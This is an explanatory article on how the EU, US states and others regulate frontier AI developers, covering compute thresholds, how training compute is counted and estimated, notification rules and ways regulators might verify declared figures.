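# How governments regulate frontier AI developers: size thresholds, duties and co-regulation

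## Why laws single out the developers of the largest AI models

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws, bills and official guidelines that place duties on the companies that train the most capable AI models. The first binding rule, a US reporting order, was issued in October 2023 and lasted less than fifteen months. As of December 2026, the European Union, South Korea and California have rules in force, and New York and Illinois have laws whose first duties begin in January 2027. Japan, the United Kingdom and the US federal government rely mainly on guidance and voluntary agreements.

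Most other AI laws regulate how AI is used. A rule on hiring software, for instance, binds the vendor and the employer, whichever model the software uses. Frontier rules bind the few firms that make the biggest models, largely regardless of how customers use them.

### Models, compute, developers and deployers

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many different tasks. A chatbot, a coding assistant and a legal search tool may all run on the same one. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of California's frontier AI statute, defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The European Union uses the term "general-purpose AI model" and defines it similarly, as a model that shows significant generality, performs a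 wide range of distinct tasks competently, and is suitable for building into other products.

A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models of its time. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) describes the term as marking a model's position relative to others, not a technology, which makes it awkward to put in a statute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that four AI companies founded in 2023, applies the label to a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. Nobody can apply that test until the model exists. Legislators have mostly preferred training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A company can estimate this number, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), before training starts.

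The US state laws set their threshold at 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the rated peak of Nvidia's H100, would take more than 3,000 years to reach that total. Thirty thousand such chips running continuously at that speed would take about 39 days. The EU's threshold for its strictest class of model is a tenth as high, at 10^25.

The developer is the company that trains an AI model, and the deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system in its work. EU law usually calls the developer the "provider". Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator, reproduces the EU definition of a provider as a body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether for payment or free. A hospital that runs a triage chatbot is a deployer, and the firm that trained the model inside the chatbot is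 a provider. A third firm often builds the chatbot itself. In the American state laws, however, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, which the developer does.

### The case for regulating the developer

One argument is that thousands of products can run on a single foundation model, so a dangerous ability or a security hole in the model turns up in all of them. A regulator that looked only at uses would have to find the same fault separately in the bank, the school and the hospital, and none of the three could repair it. A duty on the developer means the fault is dealt with once, in the model itself.

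Control matters at least as much, because before release only the developer can test the model in full, retrain it or hold it back. According to Rijo, developers at this stage usually test whether a model gives meaningful help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with cyberattacks, or with autonomous action beyond human control, and compare the results with limits they have set in advance. A deployer typically gets access through an interface and sees none of this. Some of the risks also arise before there is any deployer, so a law on customers' uses would miss them. California's statute covers the risk from a developer's internal use of its own models, and it requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, against theft.

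The last argument is that few firms can afford to train such a model, so the rules burden few firms. An earlier Californian bill gives an idea of the sums, as it would have covered models above 10^26 operations only if the computing cost at least $100 million. According to Rijo, the research group Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 operations in June 2025, from 12 developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cites Epoch's figures for May 2026, which show three models above 10^26, from xAI and OpenAI, and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The two tallies are inconsistent, since the later one is smaller. Both depend on outside estimates of training compute, which companies rarely publish, so the true count above 10^26 is probably higher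 than three, but the number of developers is small either way.

That last argument is weaker than the other two, because it shows only that regulation would be cheap to administer. It also depends on capable models staying expensive. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the earlier bill in 2024, he objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones it covered, or more so. The legislature partly agreed in its findings for the 2025 act. It wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but wrote that their models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

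A more basic objection to regulating developers is that harm happens when models are used. A developer cannot foresee everything a customer will do, and once it publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, it can no longer change or withdraw the copies. State laws partly account for this. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* preserves a large developer's right to argue that some other person or factor is responsible for the harm. The EU's AI Act places duties on model providers and on those who build or use AI in high-risk settings. Regulating developers therefore works best as an addition to rules on use.

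### Who writes the rule and who enforces it

These instruments fall on a scale according to who writes the detailed rules and who can punish a breach. At one end is direct regulation, where the state does both. Under New York's registration duty, for example, a large developer must file a disclosure statement in the form that a state office prescribes, and the office can fine it $1,000 for each day the statement is missing.

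Under co-regulation, the state sets the duties and supervises them while industry works out the detailed standards. The best-known example is the EU's treatment of general-purpose models, which CSIS calls "coregulatory". The AI Act sets a few broadly worded duties for the most powerful models, and a voluntary code of practice explains what they mean in detail. Guidelines are less binding, since officials write them but a company that ignores them faces no fine. Self-regulation leaves the most to companies, which write their own rules and police themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, a public commitment to match safeguards to a model's dangerous abilities, began as self-regulation.

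Statutes usually combine self-regulation with government control. California has each large developer write its own safety framework, which explains how it assesses and limits severe risks. The developer must address ten listed topics and publish the framework, and the state's attorney general can sue if the company breaks it. The legislature found that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The statute therefore made a voluntary practice enforceable. Whether that counts as co-regulation is arguable, because no industry body writes a common standard, no official approves the framework, and a developer that commits to little in its framework has few commitments that can be enforced.

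### From voluntary pledges to statutes

In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading American developers. On 30 October that year President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to require reports from any company training or planning to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. The company had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, its protection of the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. A lower threshold of 10^23 operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. The order did not require developers to get a licence or give the government power to block a release. President Trump revoked it on 20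 January 2025, but CSIS finds that its compute threshold is still the reference point for most US state bills and became a benchmark for the negotiators of the EU AI Act.

In February 2024 a team in Japan's governing party drafted a co-regulatory bill for the largest developers, but it never became law. The EU's AI Act began in 2021 as a draft law about uses of AI, and legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models before adopting it in mid-2024. In California, Governor Newsom vetoed a first bill, SB 1047, and signed a second, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists what the second bill left out: a compulsory shutdown capability, duties that began before training, yearly outside audits, and penalties tied to the cost of computing. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for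 Frontier AI Models*, an amendment on 27 March 2026 that brought its definitions into line with California's. On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the third state to enact such a law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Illinois act goes further than the other two by requiring a yearly independent audit, which California had dropped.

CSIS concludes from this record that the heaviest proposals have failed and that those close to existing industry practice have passed. It also finds that the laws are converging on the same core duties. This convergence is weak evidence that the shared approach is right, because largely the same companies lobbied everywhere and some of the same experts advised on both sides of the Atlantic. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, publicly supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU code.

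### Where the rules stand in December 2026

According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the EU's AI Office has formal powers to investigate and enforce from 2 August 2026, though older models generally have another year to comply. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine rises with the size of the company, while the American maximums are flat. California and New York treat a frontier developer as large above $500 million in yearly revenue, and a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that amount. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds the thresholds in the California, New York and Illinois laws materially identical.

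Congress has passed no comparable law. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on 2 December that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes federal policy as largely voluntary, based on government cybersecurity evaluations and company pledges called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Negotiations continue over how far it would displace state law.

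| Instrument | Status | Coverage test | Who writes the detail | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Basic duties from about 10^23 FLOP (Commission guidelines); systemic risk presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or by designation | Independent experts, with industry taking part, in a voluntary code of practice; Commission supervises | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
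| California: SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Above 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million revenue | Each large developer, in its own safety framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York: RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Each large developer; a state office may add rules | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois: SB 315 | Signed; registration from 1 January 2027, safety framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Same as California | Each large developer; an independent auditor checks compliance | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
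| South Korea: AI Basic Act | In force since 22 January 2026; grace period of at least a year before fines | Safety duties from 10^26 FLOP, with further criteria; separate duties for high-impact and generative AI | Government, by decree and guidelines | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| Japan: AI Promotion Act | Fully in force since September 2025 | No size test | Government, in non-binding guidelines | None |
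| US federal level | No statute; voluntary testing and pledges; FRONTIER Act pending | None in force; the bill would use 10^26 operations | Companies and agencies, by agreement | None under the voluntary schemes |
| United Kingdom | No statute specific to frontier models; AI Security Institute tests models by agreement | None | Companies, in their own safety frameworks | None specific to frontier models |

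## How a model's training compute is counted and compared with a legal threshold

Whether a rule covers a model usually depends on three training-compute thresholds. The European Commission regards a model above 10^23 FLOP as probably general-purpose, the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and the laws of California, New York and Illinois define a foundation model above 10^26 FLOP as a frontier model. These thresholds are far enough apart that a rough compute estimate is enough to classify most models. Near a threshold, the classification depends on which computation the developer includes, how it estimates the total, and who has to prove what.

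### An indicator, a presumption and a definition

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model gives no number. The 10^23 figure comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the Act. A recital in the Act's preamble mentions models with at least a billion parameters (broadly, the model's weights). To convert this into compute, the Commission estimated how much eight unnamed models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters had used in training, and got figures from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A model meets the criterion if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text.

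This criterion is only an indicator, so evidence can outweigh it in either direction. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP meets the criterion but is not general-purpose, because it performs only one task. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is still general-purpose if it is competent at a wide range of tasks. The Guidelines do not bind companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

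The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts. It raised the figure to 10^23 because the smallest models behind the draft were research projects by universities and non-profits, which it did not think the Act should cover. Many models still exceed the higher figure. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 when the Guidelines came out, and another 126 that might be.

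The 10^25 FLOP threshold has a stronger legal basis because it is in the Act itself. Holistic AI's *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, a copy of Article 51 checked against the official text, confirms that the wording has not changed since adoption. The legal test for the top class is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them, so the Commission does not have to prove it. The provider can rebut this presumption but has to supply the evidence. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

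The American state laws make 10^26 operations part of a definition, so a developer cannot avoid coverage by showing that its model performs poorly. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations is covered even if it is disappointing, while an excellent one trained with 9 × 10^25 is not.

The three numbers also differ in how easily officials can change them. The Commission can change the 10^23 indicator by reissuing its Guidelines. It needs a delegated act to change the 10^25 presumption, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states can block. Changing California's 10^26 threshold would take a new statute, although Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the state's Department of Technology may recommend new definitions before 1 January 2027.

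### What goes into the total

Developers train large models in stages. In pre-training, the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) while software adjusts the model's parameters so that it predicts the next token better. Fine-tuning continues this process on smaller, selected sets of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Some of the training data may be synthetic, meaning a model generated it.

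For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission asks providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. For models without systemic risk, it counts only the compute that directly updates the parameters. The table shows how the broader rule applies.

| Activity | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes |
| Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other updates to the parameters | Yes |
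| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Yes, including samples the developer discards |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-team tests | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments that only taught the staff something | No |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No |
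| Training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

A developer has to count the compute used to generate samples it discards when selecting training data. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten.

The Commission did not follow its own advisers on synthetic data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommended leaving out reusable synthetic data altogether because a developer can store it, sell it or use it to train a different model, as with a data set written by people. The study also noted that the compute needed per useful sample depends on how selective the developer is, so no standard figure exists. But it acknowledged that a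 recital in the Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to include, which left the Commission little room to exclude it. The Commission compromised by counting only non-public synthetic data, so a developer that published its data would have a lower total than one that used the same compute but kept its data private.

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. If the larger "parent" model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and the smaller model takes 8 × 10^24, the smaller model stays under the EU threshold, because the developer does not have to add the compute used to train the parent. The compute the parent uses to generate training text for the smaller model does seem to count, because the text is non-public synthetic data, but generating text takes much less compute than training. Critics of compute as a measure of capability often cite cases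 like this.

Reinforcement learning can have the opposite effect, because generating attempts may take far more compute than learning from them. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. The search for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, roughly 500 times the 10^11 FLOP used to train on that move. They would count the search, since its results depended on the model's state at the time and would have been of little use to another model. The search would also count under the Commission's general rule.

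The Commission treats everything that a provider builds on one large pre-training run as the same model, before and after release, so the provider must add the compute used for later work to the same total. A developer that keeps updating a model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore exceed the threshold a year after launch.

California and New York also use a running total, which includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. If a developer pre-trained a model with 3.6 × 10^25 operations and then used 7 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total of 1.06 × 10^26 would make the model a frontier model. The state laws give much less detail than the Commission. They don't list exclusions or cover synthetic data or distillation, so a company near 10^26 has to decide for itself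 what counts as part of a "training run".

### Two ways to estimate the total

The European Commission accepts any sound method of estimation and describes two. The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute is N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the average share of that peak the chips achieved. For example, a run on 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, that lasts 90 days (7.776 million seconds) at 40% utilisation uses 100,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.4, or about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about three times the American threshold and 31 times the EU's.

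Utilisation is the hardest of the four to know in advance. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other chips, and Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. In the example, that range gives a total between 1.6 × 10^26 and 4.7 × 10^26, which is above every threshold. But with 30,000 chips instead of 100,000, the same 90 days give 4.7 × 10^25 at 20% and 1.4 × 10^26 at 60%. The developer would then have a frontier model under American state law at 60% utilisation but not at 20%.

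Chips run faster on less precise numbers, and halving the number of bits typically doubles the peak speed in operations per second. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so the developer has to use the peak speed for the number format in which it trained the model.

The architecture method does not need any information about chips. For large language models of the usual type, called transformers, the formula is

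C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six comes from counting operations. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which makes six in all. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens comes to 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. It is over the EU line and under the American one, so its developer would have systemic-risk duties in Europe but no frontier duties in California.

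The formula is crude but works well. Erben and colleagues tested it on Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, almost the same as the example. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25, about 6% below the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation that allowed for long training texts. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, P is the number in use. A model with two trillion parameters that uses 400 billion for each token would have the same total as the example.

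The same arithmetic gives the compute used to generate synthetic data. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about two operations per parameter. If the 400-billion-parameter model generated a trillion tokens and the developer kept a tenth of them, all trillion would still count, adding 8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about 2% of the pre-training total, which would rarely matter unless the model was already close to a threshold.

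Across 23 models with enough published detail to use both methods, Erben and colleagues found that the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The hardware method counts everything that ran on the chips, even work that the rules exclude. The architecture method lets a developer attribute compute to each stage of training but requires it to reveal the size of the model and its training data, which companies often treat as trade secrets. The study recommended that providers report both estimates and use an average. The Commission did not adopt this recommendation, and providers may use just one method.

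### What the 30% margin allows

Under the Guidelines, an estimate must be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. The provider must also document its method, assumptions and the uncertainty.

The margin doesn't affect whether the model at 3.6 × 10^25 exceeds the EU line, because its true value would lie between about 2.5 × 10^25 and 4.7 × 10^25. It matters for models with a true total between roughly 7 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25. A provider that honestly estimates 9 × 10^24 may end up at 1.17 × 10^25 without having notified the Commission. Another that estimates 1.1 × 10^25 may end up at 7.7 × 10^24, having notified unnecessarily.

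The margin allows for imprecise estimates, but it does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25. The presumption in the Act depends on the compute that the developer actually used, and the Commission expects a provider with an estimate below the threshold to keep tracking its use and to notify as soon as it learns that the total will exceed it. A provider with a best estimate of 1.2 × 10^25 cannot subtract 30% to avoid notifying. A harder case is a provider whose two methods give 8 × 10^24 and 1.12 × 10^25, a gap that matches the average in the Joint Research Centre study and is wider than the margin. The Guidelines leave the provider to decide which figure it believes.

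The state laws have no official margin and no approved method. They also give the public less to check, because the transparency report that a developer publishes with a new frontier model need not include a compute figure, according to Gluck's list of its required contents.

### From the estimate to the Commission's decision

Because companies reserve chips well in advance, the European Commission expects a provider to estimate a model's total training compute before it starts the large pre-training run. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks. The provider reports the estimate in FLOP to two significant figures ("3.6 × 10^25" for the example) and describes how it reached that figure. Providers that were already training or planning such a model when the duties began on 2 August 2025 had two weeks from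 that date to notify the Commission.

When a provider knows that its model will meet the threshold is partly a matter of judgement. Erben and colleagues set out six points in a model's development, from infrastructure planning 3 to 12 months before training to the end of the run. They suggest that developers are typically certain one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins. This is an educated guess, based on limited public information and informal conversations with company employees. If it is right, a provider that becomes certain one week before the run and takes its full two weeks to notify would do so a week into the run.

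With the notification, the provider may argue that its model should not be in the top class. It has to show that the model's specific characteristics mean that, exceptionally, it does not present systemic risks. In practice, this means using benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model does not exist yet, to show that the model will not match the most advanced ones. The Commission also advises providers to include details such as the architecture, the number of parameters and the training techniques. It does not accept the argument that safeguards make the model safe, because it sees them as a way to manage risks that the model still poses.

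Erben and colleagues note that before training a model, a provider will struggle to demonstrate anything about it beyond comparing its design with existing models. But the Commission does not regard "the most advanced models" as a fixed level, and it will consider how far a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. As the largest training runs grow, it should become easier to argue that a model just above the threshold is no longer among the most capable.

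The Commission then accepts or rejects the arguments and gives its reasons. The evidence must call the presumption "manifestly" into question, which is a demanding standard. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft of the decision and let it respond and see the file. Submitting arguments does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, it confirms that the model has been in the top class since it met the condition. If it accepts them, the extra duties end when the provider hears of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if the information proves wrong or incomplete, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

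If a provider never notifies the Commission, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative. The duties still apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the provider risks a fine.

### When a firm modifies someone else's model

Many companies take an existing model and train it further. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes a provider itself, so the European Commission supplied a rule. The company becomes the provider of the modified model if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

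For the model at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the one-third threshold is 1.2 × 10^25. Under the architecture formula, a firm would reach it by training all 400 billion parameters on five trillion more tokens, a third of the original 15 trillion. Few firms train on anything like that scale. Erben and colleagues estimated that Meta's own supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 took about 1% of the pre-training compute. The closest public case in their study is R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which used about 20% of its total compute for post-training. That is a quarter of the pre-training compute, so an outside firm that did the same work on someone else's model would still be below the threshold. The Commission describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

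If the modifying firm does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. This is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. The firm in the example would reach the systemic-risk figure after about 1.4 trillion tokens instead of five trillion. A firm that builds on a very large model with undisclosed compute thus faces a lower threshold than one whose supplier publishes the figure.

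The consequences of crossing the threshold depend on the original model. If it was an ordinary general-purpose model, the firm's documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary only have to cover the modification. If the original had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, and the firm must notify the Commission and take on all the systemic-risk duties. The Commission's reason is that the original developer could not have foreseen the effects of such extensive retraining. The original developer can also remain the provider, and who controls the weights may be an important factor in deciding this when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online interface.

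The American state laws have no one-third rule. In Gluck's summary, a frontier developer is someone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and intends to use at least the threshold amount of compute on it. No court has settled the point, but a firm that adds 1.2 × 10^25 operations to another company's model would apparently not qualify, even if the combined total passed 10^26, because it did not use that much itself.

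### Checking the declared figure

These counts and comparisons rely on what companies report about themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the rules in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none had an independent technical way to verify reported compute or detect undisclosed training runs. When the Guidelines appeared, Wouter Seinen, a partner at the law firm Pinsent Masons, objected that it was unclear how the Commission planned to audit the figures.

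In the Joint Research Centre study, which covers this in the most detail, Erben and colleagues distinguish a developer that understates a model's training compute from one that never declares a training run. A regulator can catch understatement by comparing estimates based on different evidence, such as hardware, architecture and electricity use. This would be feasible now because the Commission already has the power to request the necessary documents.

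The example shows how such a check could work. At 40% utilisation, a run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 25 million chip-hours, or about 64 days on 16,384 chips, the size of the cluster that Meta used for Llama 3.1. Suppose the developer declared 9 × 10^24 instead, just under the EU threshold. If the regulator knew about the 25 million chip-hours, the declared figure would imply a utilisation of 10%, half the lowest normal rate, and the developer would need to explain the gap. The study gives a tenfold gap as its example of an implausible one, since honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, but a regulator that waited for a tenfold gap would miss this fourfold one. According to the study, a developer that falsified all its figures consistently would also pass.

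Cloud companies could provide independent evidence, because their billing records show how many chips each customer used and for how long. These records give only an upper limit on the size of a training run. The method is weaker when the developer owns its data centres or belongs to the same group as the cloud company, and a developer could split a run between several suppliers. The legal obstacles may be greater than the technical ones. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need cooperation from other governments, especially the United States. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version in which a developer asks its cloud company for the records and submits them as proof.

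To find undeclared training runs, regulators need to know who has enough chips to carry them out. They could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks must under anti-money-laundering rules. They could also track large computing clusters using company announcements, chip sales and, as a last resort, satellite images. Few organisations own clusters of the necessary size, which makes this easier.

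A regulator can also compare a model's declared compute with its performance. Models improve fairly predictably with more compute, so one that does much better on benchmarks than its declared total would suggest deserves a closer look. This check would produce false alarms, because a distilled model can legitimately perform well for its compute, so a high score is better treated as a reason to ask questions than as proof of under-reporting. Employees are another source of information, and the Act already extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it.

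The most reliable way to check training compute would be to measure it in the chips. Nvidia's H100 already has internal counters that track floating-point operations, but Ansari considers them weak evidence against a dishonest owner, because they were built for debugging and are accessible through the chip's own software. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop tamper-resistant metering, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough to be useful. Software that recognises AI training from a data centre's activity is closer to use. It was 95% accurate across ten types of model in one test, but nobody has systematically tested it against developers trying to disguise their work.

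## How well compute thresholds work, and the other tests used beside them

An accurate compute figure helps a regulator only if models trained with more compute are also more dangerous, which nobody has shown directly. Researchers have shown that more compute tends to make models more capable, and legislators have assumed that the most capable models carry the greatest risks. The link between compute and capability has weakened since the White House chose a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023, and researchers still have a poor understanding of how capability relates to risk.

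### Why legislators chose compute

Much of the appeal of compute thresholds is that a developer can estimate training compute while it is still planning a run, but it has no benchmark scores until the model exists and no user numbers until after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned when he vetoed SB 1047, recommends considering when developers will know whether they meet any given threshold. A developer that learns after release that a law covers it cannot go back and choose different training data.

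Two other criteria for choosing a threshold quantity are how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute is fairly easy to measure because established methods exist. It is harder to verify for now, since no regulator monitors the chips developers use.

Training costs also rise with compute, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small firms without a written exemption. Even critics value the clear answer a threshold gives. *Beyond FLOPs*, a critique by the Cravath lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, accepts that developers need a bright line, because a qualitative test with several parts would leave too many of them unsure whether the rules apply.

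Training compute predicts a model's general capability better than its performance on a specific task. Erben and colleagues cite Epoch AI's data on 231 language models, in which larger training runs produced models that predicted the next word better. Average benchmark scores across many tasks also rise with compute, though the correlation is weak. For any single task, compute is an unreliable guide. This is a problem because frontier laws mostly target a few abilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and two models with the same training compute may differ widely in either.

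### Capability gained without more training compute

Engineers keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute. On GSM8K, a standard set of school-level maths problems, a model once needed about 34 billion parameters to get 80% of the answers right. Erben and colleagues describe later work that raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68% by fine-tuning it on good synthetic data, using about 2% as much compute as its original training. A model with 125 million parameters reached 63%. These small models do well on the test they trained for but seem to lack the larger models' flexibility across subjects.

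New architectures can also reduce training compute. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn mention Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as the usual transformers after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. If that reduction held at the frontier, a model that would have taken 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train would take about 5 × 10^24 and fall below the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

How much efficiency gains matter depends on the threshold's purpose. A fixed threshold meant to catch every model that can give real help with a bioweapon will eventually fail, because the compute needed for that ability keeps falling. Efficiency gains matter much less if the aim is to find the leading companies. Erben and colleagues point out that developers have mostly used these gains to train still bigger models, so the leaders stay well above the threshold. They recommend using compute only for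 this second purpose, to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

Reinforcement learning also weakens the link between compute and capability. An operation used for reinforcement learning may add far more reasoning ability than one used for pre-training, although both count equally towards the total. Erben and colleagues found this in DeepSeek's R1, where reinforcement learning used a fifth of the compute but produced a disproportionate share of the gains. They acknowledge that they would probably not have predicted this shift a year earlier, and warn that one model may not be representative.

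A model can also become more capable after training by doing more work on each question, such as reasoning at length before it answers or producing many answers and keeping the best. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) argues that this inference compute (the compute used to run a model) is the clearest gap in the present rules, since the thresholds in the EU and in Biden's revoked order ignore it. He suggests that a capability which needs 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that uses more inference compute. The second model would be under both the American threshold and the EU's systemic-risk threshold. These figures are illustrative, and he gives no measured case of a reduction that large. There is good evidence for the general effect, though. Epoch AI normally estimates undisclosed training compute from benchmark scores, but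 it would not do so for OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 because their scores may relate differently to training compute.

Inference compute is also hard to regulate through the developer, because a customer can supply it. Ansari reviewed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use and found that major providers already had the basic technology for fifteen of them in production. None was adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and many become less effective once people can run a model on their own hardware. He therefore keeps training thresholds as a first screen. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute works best as an easily applied initial filter and advise against using it alone.

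Compute thresholds may change how developers train their models. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that some developers will stop training just short of the threshold and release a model that makes more errors than it would have with further training. Erben and colleagues raise a related concern about merging, where a developer combines two separately trained models. Adding the two compute totals could double the count without doubling the capability, and so discourage a useful technique. Both concerns are plausible, but neither group gives an example of a developer that has acted this way.

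### How many models the thresholds catch

Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, up to about the middle of 2025, and grades each compute estimate. Only nine models have the top grade. They come from Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Inflection and several Chinese developers, and none are from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Eight models have no estimate, only a judgement that they are probably over the threshold: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o1, o3 and Sora, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Veo 2 and Veo 3. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models are also over it.

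When a developer publishes nothing useful about a model's training compute, Epoch AI often estimates it from benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute is known. To test the method, Epoch hid the true figures for known models and estimated them again. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, was estimated at 1.5 × 10^25, wrongly placing it above the EU threshold.

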